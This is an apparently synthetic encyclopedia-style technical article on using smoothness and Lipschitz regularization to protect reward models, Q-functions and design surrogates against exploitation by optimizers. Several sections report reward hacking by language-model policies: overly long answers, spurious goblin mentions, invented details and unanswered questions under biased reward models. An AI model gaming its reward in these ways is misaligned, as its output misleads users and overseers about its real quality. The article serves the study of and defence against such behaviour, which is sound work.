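# Smoothness regularization of reward models and value functions against exploitation by optimizers

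## Learned objectives and how optimizers exploit them

Smoothness regularization is a family of training techniques that limit how sharply a neural network's output can change. One use is to protect learned objectives, which are networks whose output an optimizer tries to maximize. A learned objective stands in for a true objective that is too resource-intensive or too vague to measure at every step. It is accurate near its training examples, but nothing keeps the optimizer near them. The optimizer moves towards the inputs that score highest, and some inputs score highly only because the network overestimates them. Exploitation means raising the learned objective's score without raising the true objective. When the learned objective is a reward, exploitation is usually called reward hacking.

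Smoothness regularization is meant to make a score change slowly, so that it cannot rise sharply to a false peak right beside data where it is correct. However, researchers use "smoothness" loosely to mean low slope with respect to the input, consistency under small perturbations of the input, flatness in the network's parameters, and sometimes the effect of training on adversarial examples (inputs found by searching for ones the network scores wrongly). A network can have one of these properties without the others.

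Much the same problem arises in training language models, learning to control robots from recorded data, and designing molecules and materials.

### Reward models in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to score the preferred response higher. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, set out in its usual form:

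$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $D$ the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$. If the two responses score 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss on the pair is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference in scores, and raising the score of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ always lowers it. This holds even when the two responses are worded almost identically, so the loss does not discourage the reward model from having a steep slope.

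The language model under training, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement, and the whole term is called the KL penalty.

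The penalty restrains exploitation and real improvement alike. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) approximate in their experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, just as a response that deserved the extra point would. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a small case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned this pattern and kept apologizing until the training run collapsed.

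### Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning an agent learns to act from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. Take a simulated running robot and a recording of an expert controller driving it. Each entry in the log holds a state $s$, the action $a$ that the controller took, the reward $r$ that followed, and the next state $s'$. The learned objective is a Q-function, or critic, written $Q_\theta(s,a)$. It estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Training fits it by regression to the Bellman target $q$:

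$$q = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a'), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a) - q)^2\big]$$

$D$ is now the log, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is a recent copy of the Q-function, and $a'$ ranges over every action available in the next state, including actions that never appear in the log for that state. When actions are continuous, as in controlling a robot's joints, the maximum is hard to compute, so a second network, the policy, learns to output high-scoring actions.

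In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert policy in HalfCheetah, a simulated running benchmark. The resulting policy earned negative returns, while its Q-function predicted very large positive returns. Adding more recordings did not close the gap, so overfitting to a small sample does not explain it.

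### Surrogates in offline design

Suppose a laboratory has measured the strength of a few thousand alloys and wants a stronger one, but each new measurement takes weeks. It can fit a surrogate, a regression model of the expensive quantity, and search for a design that the surrogate rates highly:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_\phi(x_i) - v_i\big)^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f_\phi(x_t)$$

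The $N$ designs $x_i$ have measured values $v_i$, and $f_\phi(x)$ is the prediction of a surrogate with parameters $\phi$. The second formula describes the search, which at step $t$ moves the current design $x_t$ a short way in the direction $\nabla_x f_\phi$, where the prediction rises fastest, with step size $\eta$. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) starts this search from the best design in the data and returns the design it reaches after a fixed number of steps.

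Adjusting a network's input by gradient ascent on its output is a common way to construct adversarial examples, and it tends to produce them when the network is a learned objective too. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the data usually cover only a small part of the input space, so a naive optimizer can easily move outside it. The resulting designs are often invalid, according to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023).

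### Why maximization selects errors

A learned objective need not be biased for this to happen. Let each candidate's score be its true value plus an error that is zero on average, and suppose that both vary by about one unit, independently and following a normal distribution. Pick the candidate with the highest score. Out of ten candidates the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is really worth 1.1. Out of a thousand it scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. A candidate wins partly by being good and partly by having a lucky error, and a wider search finds more of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a true value $X$, an independent error $Z$ and an observed score $\hat{x}$, exact when both are normal:

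$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the apparent gain that is real. In the example it is one half.

Under this rule, more optimization gains less than the score predicts but never does harm, because the winner's true value keeps rising with its score. Optimization can do harm only if the errors differ from place to place. Suppose 100 candidates lie near the training data, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and another 100 lie off-support, far from any of the data, where errors have a standard deviation of 1. If all 200 are equally good, the largest error will be about 0.25 in the nearby group and about 2.5 in the distant group, so the winner almost always comes from off-support. If the distant candidates are also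 worse, as invalid designs are, the search lowers the true objective while raising the score. Where the errors fall matters much more than their average size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. This reward still ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest scorer does no damage.

Offline reinforcement learning adds a second mechanism. A reward model or a surrogate normally stays fixed while the optimizer works on it, so its errors keep their size. A Q-function supplies its own training targets. When the maximum in the Bellman target lands on an overrated action in state $s'$, the inflated value enters the target for the state before it, the regression copies it there, and the next round passes it further back. This use of one's own estimates as targets is called bootstrapping.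 Kumar and colleagues bound the accumulation. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds and $\delta_k$ the new error made in round $k$, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

If every round adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error can approach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ at the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that can interact with its environment would try the overrated action, receive less reward than expected and correct the estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that the offline setting lacks this correction.

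### The gold-reward test

Measuring exploitation requires knowing the true objective, which in RLHF means collecting far more human judgments than is affordable. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a reward model, an approach that later work has widely copied. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter model, the gold reward, as the true objective and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

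They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the proxy score went on rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, simple curves fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

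The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ capture the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ capture the later damage. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller damage coefficients. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not increase the gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

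The gold model in this test is itself a reward model, so it may share more of the proxy's mistakes than a human judge would. The test also can't detect differences between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want. But researchers can run it thousands of times, and it still detects exploitation of the proxy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain from reinforcement learning was not matched by a gain in gold reward, though with the paper's KL penalty the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing.

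More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. Their theory treats optimization as choosing among random candidates using noisy comparisons, much like the toy example above, and the fit suggests that this is a reasonable description.

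### Narrow false peaks and broad wrong trends

Gao and colleagues suspect that gold reward falls mostly because of inputs outside the reward model's training distribution. This explanation covers two kinds of error that need different remedies.

A narrow false peak is a place where the score rises sharply over a short distance and then falls again. A broad wrong trend is a real pattern in the data that the network extends beyond the range where it holds. Suppose that each extra 100 words adds a point of quality to an answer up to 300 words, and that length adds nothing after that. A reward model that extends the line will overrate a 900-word answer by six points. Suppose also that an odd five-word ending raises any answer's score by six points. The two errors are equally large, but the score rises by 0.01 points per word with length and by 1.2 points per word with the ending. A cap of 0.1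 points per word would cut the false gain from the ending to half a point but leave the length error unchanged.

Design problems offer the clearest candidates for narrow peaks, because the search follows the network's gradient directly. In *RoMA*, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) describe the main difficulty as the search in effect producing adversarial inputs, whose true value the network greatly overestimates. They attribute this to the network's brittleness. In text, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) attacks reward models with meaningless strings. Such a string is on a narrow peak only if its score drops quickly when a few words change, which a high score alone does not show.

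Most documented reward hacking by language models looks broad. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, found that lower-capacity models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in production, where a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style scored outputs mentioning goblins or gremlins above outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Mentions of the creatures spread through its models' answers, even where nobody had asked for that style.

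Wang and colleagues showed experimentally how systematic such preferences can be. One of their reward models, built on the Qwen language model, scored confident detail above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of trials. Another, built on Llama, gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Length and a few surface habits, such as formatting and lists of resources, accounted for at most about half of the gain that was not reflected in the gold reward.

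## What a limit on slope guarantees and where it fails

Capping a reward model at 0.1 points per word, as in the example of the odd five-word ending, limits its Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in output to distance moved in the input. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, define the constant of a function $f$ as the smallest $L \ge 0$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

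The constant depends on the units of distance. A score that rises by one point per 100 words has a constant of 0.01 if distance is in words and 1 if it is in hundreds of words. Designs and robot actions are lists of numbers, so they have an obvious distance once someone has chosen the units, but researchers have to construct a distance for text. The constant limits steepness, not curvature. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the definition of smoothness used in optimization theory, which calls a function "$L$-smooth" when its gradient changes slowly, so even a very steep straight line is perfectly smooth in that sense.

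### Error and regret bounds

Suppose that a learned objective $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, that the true objective $f^*$ has constant $L^*$, and that the two differ by at most $e$ at every data point. Take a candidate $x$ whose nearest data point $x_i$ lies at distance $d$. Between $x_i$ and $x$ the learned score changes by at most $Ld$ and the true value by at most $L^*d$. Adding the mismatch at $x_i$ itself gives

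$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)| \le e + (L+L^*)\,d$$

Smoothness regularization can lower $L$ but not $L^*$, which is a property of the problem. With $e = 0.1$ and $L = L^* = 1$, the error is at most 0.5 at a distance of 0.2 and at most 4.1 at a distance of 2.

In *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) derive a similar bound for offline design and offline reinforcement learning, but replace $L + L^*$ with $L_e$, the Lipschitz constant of the error. $L_e$ is never larger than $L + L^*$, and is much smaller if the learned score rises and falls together with the true one. They warn that $L_e$ is hard to obtain without structural knowledge of the true objective, and suggest estimating it from how much the error changes between pairs of data points. This estimate needs points that the model did not fit in training, because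 a network that reproduces its training data exactly has zero error at every training point. The pairwise slopes are then all zero, however large the error is between those points.

The error bound leads to a bound on regret, the true value lost by trusting the learned objective. Write $B = e + (L+L^*)d$. Let the optimizer search all candidates within distance $d$ of the data and return $\hat{x}$, the one with the highest score, and let $x_{\text{best}}$ be the candidate in the same region with the highest true value. Then

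$$f^*(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; f(\hat{x}) - B \;\ge\; f(x_{\text{best}}) - B \;\ge\; f^*(x_{\text{best}}) - 2B$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because $\hat{x}$ has the highest score. The loss is at most $2B$ because the model may score $\hat{x}$ up to $B$ too high and the best candidate up to $B$ too low. The guarantee no longer holds once the search goes further than $d$, which a slope cap does not prevent.

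A limit on slope constrains a function more tightly where the data are denser. For a function of one variable between 0 and 1, *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) points out that its values at $m$ evenly spaced points and a limit $L$ on its slope determine it only to within a constant times $L/m$. No fitting method can do better with that information alone. Doubling the number of points halves the uncertainty in one dimension, but in ten dimensions, halving the spacing of a grid takes about a thousand times as many points.

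### A worked example

Let the true objective be $f^*(x) = x - x^2/4$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x=2$ and then falls ever more steeply. The data are exact measurements at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, with values 0, 0.75 and 1. A surrogate can pass through all three points and still have a narrow spike that reaches 5 at $x = 1.5$. An optimizer that finds the spike returns $x = 1.5$ with a predicted value of 5, but the true value there is about 0.94, slightly less than the best value in the data.

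The surrogate needs a slope of at least 8.5 to climb from 0.75 to 5 in half a unit. A cap of 1, the steepest slope of the true objective between 0 and 2, rules that out. Because the score is 0.75 at $x=1$ and 1 at $x=2$, the cap limits it to at most $0.75 + (x-1)$ and at most $1 + (2-x)$ between those points. The two limits meet at $x = 1.625$, so a surrogate that fits the data and obeys the cap can score at most 1.375 between $x=1$ and $x=2$, and can overrate a design there by at most 0.41. One more measurement, at $x=1.5$, would lower the maximum score to 1.22.

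The general form of this argument is a theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. If a function $h$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $M$ and takes the value $v_i$ at each data point $x_i$, then everywhere

$$\max_i\big(v_i - M\|x-x_i\|\big) \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; \min_i\big(v_i + M\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

*Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) notes that the tightest upper bound does not always come from the nearest data point. At $x = 1.55$, the nearest measurement, at $x = 2$, limits the score to 1.45, but the measurement at $x = 1$ has a lower value and limits the score to 1.3.

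The same cap does little outside the data. Suppose that the surrogate joins the data points with straight lines and extends the last one, whose slope of 0.25 is well under the cap. It scores $x = 10$ at 3, while the true value there is $-15$. An optimizer free to search up to $x = 10$ picks that point, because the score keeps rising. The error bound still holds but is too loose to help, because the true objective has a slope of $-4$ at $x = 10$, so with a cap of 1 the bound allows an error of $(1+4)\times 8 = 40$. A tighter cap would not exclude the extended line. The data rise by 0.75 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so any surrogate that fits them needs a cap of at least 0.75, which is three times that line's slope.

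Neural networks tend to extrapolate in this way. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained plain feedforward networks on nonlinear functions and examined their predictions beyond the training range. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Along lines outward from the origin, the predictions became almost linear as soon as they left the training data, with linear fits explaining more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed on quadratic targets like the one in the example, but they extrapolated linear targets correctly when the training data covered every direction. Language-model reward models have a different architecture, but the length preference that Gao and colleagues describe is a broad wrong trend of the same kind.

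### Caps that are too tight

Reducing $L$ makes the bound grow more slowly with distance from the data, but below a certain point the model can no longer fit the data. With a cap of 0.5, the surrogate's scores at $x=0$ and $x=1$ can differ by at most 0.5, while the measurements differ by 0.75, so at best it is wrong by 0.125 at both. Lowering $L$ from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises $e$ in the bound from 0 to 0.125. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$, the bound on the error changes from $2d$ to $0.125 + 1.5d$, which is larger within 0.25 of the data and smaller beyond it. Some underfitting can be reasonable in exchange for the tighter bound farther away, although it adds error near the data, where the model was most reliable.

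This drawback applies only to objectives whose numerical values matter. Béthune and colleagues show that a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can draw a decision boundary as intricate as any other network's, because only the sign of its output counts, but they acknowledge that a regression model under the same limit loses expressive power. The limit still affects a classifier's confidence. According to *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a network with a low limit blurs the true probabilities where they change sharply.

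In many applications, it is an open question how steep the true objective is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base a theorem about flat optima on the assumption that the true reward has a limited slope. Under that assumption, a reward model whose score jumps too far between two similar responses must be wrong about the difference between them. They concede that the assumption depends on the chosen distance, and that in mathematical reasoning one could argue that only a single answer in a specific format deserves any reward. A true reward of that kind changes sharply around the right answer, and smoothing the reward model would flatten that change. They also acknowledge that a flat region of a reward model can be wrong.

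### Lower bounds and conservatism

The left side of the theorem's inequality suggests a different defence. If $L^*$ is known, the true value at $x$ is at least the value at the nearest data point minus $L^*d$. Other data points may give a higher floor, so the best guarantee is

$$f^*(x) \;\ge\; \max_i\big(v_i - L^*\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

An optimizer can maximize this floor instead of a fitted score. This is a form of conservatism, which means deliberately lowering scores where data are missing. If the measurements are exact and $L^*$ is valid, the chosen design is always worth at least its floor value.

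The floor must fall with distance from the data, but a smoothed model need not, because a slope limit also allows its score to rise steadily. Even the most accurate estimate can lack this safeguard. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that the midpoint between floor and ceiling has the smallest worst-case error of any estimate that relies only on the data and the slope limit. In the example with a limit of 1, the midpoint equals 1 for all $x \ge 2$, so an optimizer would not favor $x=2$ over $x=10$.

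| | $x=1.5$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | 0.94 | −15 |
| Straight-line surrogate | 0.88 | 3 |
| Ceiling with a slope limit of 1 | 1.25 | 9 |
| Midpoint with a slope limit of 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Floor with a slope limit of 1 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Floor with a slope limit of 4 | −1 | −31 |

The floor with a limit of 1 is wrong at $x=10$ because the true objective is steeper than that beyond $x=4$. A limit of 4 is valid over the whole range but makes the floor very pessimistic near the data. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes a limit on the true function's slope as an essential assumption of this family of methods. Estimating that limit from the data errs on the unsafe side, because slopes between pairs of exact measurements never exceed the true Lipschitz constant and often fall short of it. Here the largest such slope is 0.75, which would put the floor at $x=10$ at $-5$, ten points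 above the true value. Knowledge of the problem can sometimes supply a constant. For example, limits on how fast rewards and dynamics change can also limit the slope of the true Q-function.

A more basic drawback of this kind of floor is that it never recommends anything new. It drops away from every data point, so its maximum is always the best design already measured. To improve on the data, an optimizer has to rely at least in part on the learned objective's slope, and the constant $L_e$ of Suh and colleagues measures how much reliance is justified. If the model fits a data point exactly, and each unit of distance from that point raises the score by 1 and the error by at most 0.4, then every unit moved gains at least 0.6 in true value.

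### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Rescaling a model's outputs can also lower its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every reward by 0.5 halves $L$ but doesn't change how responses rank, so best-of-$n$ sampling picks the same winners. Gao and colleagues expect rescaling to make little difference to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty either, because Adam, the standard training algorithm, adjusts for the scale of the loss. Similarly, dividing a classifier's outputs by its Lipschitz constant produces a classifier with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions and is just as easy to attack.

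Under a KL penalty, rescaling does change the policy. For a positive factor $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

The factor $c$ in front does not affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the equivalent rule that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same factor preserves the optimal policy. Halving the reward is therefore the same as doubling $\beta$. If a response is overrated by one point at $\beta = 0.1$, halving the reward reduces the resulting boost from a factor of about 22,000 to about 148, but it reduces the boost for a response that deserved its extra point just as much.

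A smoothness penalty could appear to prevent reward hacking when it has only shrunk the reward. Surrogates and Q-functions are partly protected from this because regression ties their outputs to measured values or recorded rewards. Comparisons constrain a reward model's scale less. Shrinking the gaps between scores raises the Bradley–Terry loss, but a strong enough penalty outweighs that increase.

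Capping the slope during training can change what a model learns as well as shrink its output. Chiron and colleagues trained image classifiers under different caps and found that confidence matched accuracy best at a cap of about 32. If the cap only set the scale, a network trained with a cap of 1 should have needed its outputs multiplied by about 32 to match. It needed a factor of about 1.85 and was much less accurate, so the cap had done more than set the scale. A simple check for reward models is to divide $L$ by the spread of the scores, such as their standard deviation across responses to the same prompt, because shrinking alone leaves this ratio unchanged.

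The more important check is to compare policies at the same KL distance from the reference model. If a regularizer has only shrunk the reward, its curve of gold reward against KL distance will match the one produced by varying the KL weight $\beta$ with the ordinary reward model. A real improvement raises the curve. Ackermann and colleagues include a plot of this kind for a range of KL weights. The distances must match because a policy can gain more reward just by moving further from the reference model. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy with a KL budget of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, so raising the budget from 2 to 8 doubles this limit.

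Such comparisons are fair only between runs that use the same optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. For best-of-$n$ they compute the KL distance as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. The formula does not involve the reward model, so best-of-$n$ runs with the same $n$ have the same KL distance.

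In offline design, a limit on the surrogate's slope also limits how far the search can move. If the surrogate $f$ has slope at most $L$, a gradient ascent step with step size $\eta$ has length $\eta\,\|\nabla_x f\| \le \eta L$, so $T$ steps move the design at most $T\eta L$. A flatter surrogate therefore keeps the search nearer to the data even if its predictions are no more accurate. An ordinary surrogate with a smaller step size might do equally well.

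## Ways to make a neural network smooth

For a function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant is its maximum slope, meaning the largest gradient norm $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$ over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. Training methods therefore use substitutes. Some penalize the gradient at a sample of inputs, which encourages a low slope without guaranteeing it. Others compute an upper bound on the slope from the network's weights, which holds for all inputs but may be far above the true maximum.

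### Gradient penalties

The gradient penalty comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a second network scores how real they look. One version, the Wasserstein GAN, requires the scoring network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its inventors enforced this by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed the network towards very simple functions, and replaced it with a term in the training loss:

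$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_x f(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big]$$

Each $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and the weight $\lambda$ is 10. The generator is an optimizer that maximizes a learned score, so the setting resembles reward hacking. But unlike most reward models and surrogates, the scoring network keeps training on the generator's latest output.

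This penalty is two-sided, meaning that it raises slopes below 1 and lowers slopes above 1. That suits a Wasserstein GAN, whose ideal scoring network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on real and generated images. A reward model or a surrogate has no such ideal slope, so a one-sided penalty, $\max(0, \|\nabla_x f\| - 1)^2$, is the more natural choice. Even for GANs, *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reports that the one-sided form trains more stably and depends less on $\lambda$, although Gulrajani and colleagues had seen slightly better early results with the two-sided form. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) describes a third successful variant, which pulls the slope towards zero.

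The three variants treat the surrogates in the worked example differently. The straight-line surrogate has slopes of 0.75 and 0.25, and the surrogate with the spike must have a slope of at least 8.5 somewhere.

| Slope | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty | Zero-centred penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 8.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 72.25 |

All of them punish the spike heavily, but only the one-sided penalty leaves the reasonable surrogate alone.

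A gradient penalty has an effect only at the points where training evaluates it, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) warns that this leaves large parts of the input space unexamined. A penalty evaluated at the three measured designs, $x = 0$, 1 and 2, would miss a spike that lies entirely between two of them. Random points between 0 and 2 would hit a spike 0.01 wide about once in 200 draws. In ten dimensions, a spike that narrow in every direction fills only about $10^{-23}$ of the corresponding cube. Gradient ascent doesn't search at random, so it may still reach spikes that the sampling missed. The penalty's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the choice of sampling points, which for a Q-function includes the choice of actions.

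The penalty also takes a fair amount of computation, because training has to compute the gradient with respect to the input and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the parameters, which involves second derivatives. Gulrajani and colleagues had to remove batch normalization from the scoring network, because it makes each input's score depend on the other inputs in the batch.

### Spectral normalization

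Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, control the weights instead. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$, whose largest singular value $\sigma(W_k)$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The ReLU units between layers never increase distances, so for a plain feedforward network

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\| \;\le\; \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_K) \quad \text{for every } x$$

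Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix $W_k$ by its largest singular value, $\sigma(W_k)$. Each normalized matrix then has a spectral norm of 1, so a network with 1-Lipschitz activations, such as ReLU, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the output by a constant $c > 1$ raises this bound to $c$ if the task needs a steeper function. Unlike a gradient penalty, the bound also holds for inputs outside the training distribution.

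The method adds little computation. It keeps a vector $u$ for each layer. Each round sets $v$ to $W^\top u$ scaled to length 1, then sets $u$ to $Wv$ scaled to length 1, and estimates $\sigma(W)$ as $u^\top W v$. Weights change little from one update to the next, so Miyato and colleagues found that one round per update was enough, and training ran significantly faster than with a gradient penalty. The estimate can be below the true singular value but never above it, so a normalized layer may stretch vectors slightly more than intended. Relying on the guarantee therefore requires recomputing the singular values accurately after training.

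The product can be far above the true slope. Take a network with three layers of norm 2, for which the bound is 8. Let the first layer double the first coordinate of its input and halve the second, and let the second layer do the reverse:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

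Together they leave any input with positive coordinates unchanged, and the ReLU units can only set negative coordinates to zero. All the stretching comes from the third layer, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2. The bound would be exact only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if these directions are random, and each layer stretches one direction much more than all others, the true constant is smaller than the product by a factor of about $\pi$ for each activation layer. Five weight layers have four activation layers between them, which gives a factor of about 100. The bound is also loose because, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, it does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU unit is always between 0 and 1.

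Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with the steepest slopes they found by sampling. For a small classifier with two inputs, the steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points spread over the whole input region, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the bound exceeded the steepest slope found at sampled images by about 40 orders of magnitude. They argue that the sampled figure is much closer to the slope that matters in practice. That is reasonable for inputs resembling the data, but an optimizer may reach inputs that do not resemble it.

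When training caps the product, a loose bound makes the network flatter than intended. Scaling the three-layer example down until its product is 1 leaves a true slope of 0.25, but the data in the worked example require a slope of 0.75. Training can partly compensate by aligning the layers. But capped layers also shrink the training signal as it travels back through the network, which *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) identifies as a cause of vanishing gradients.

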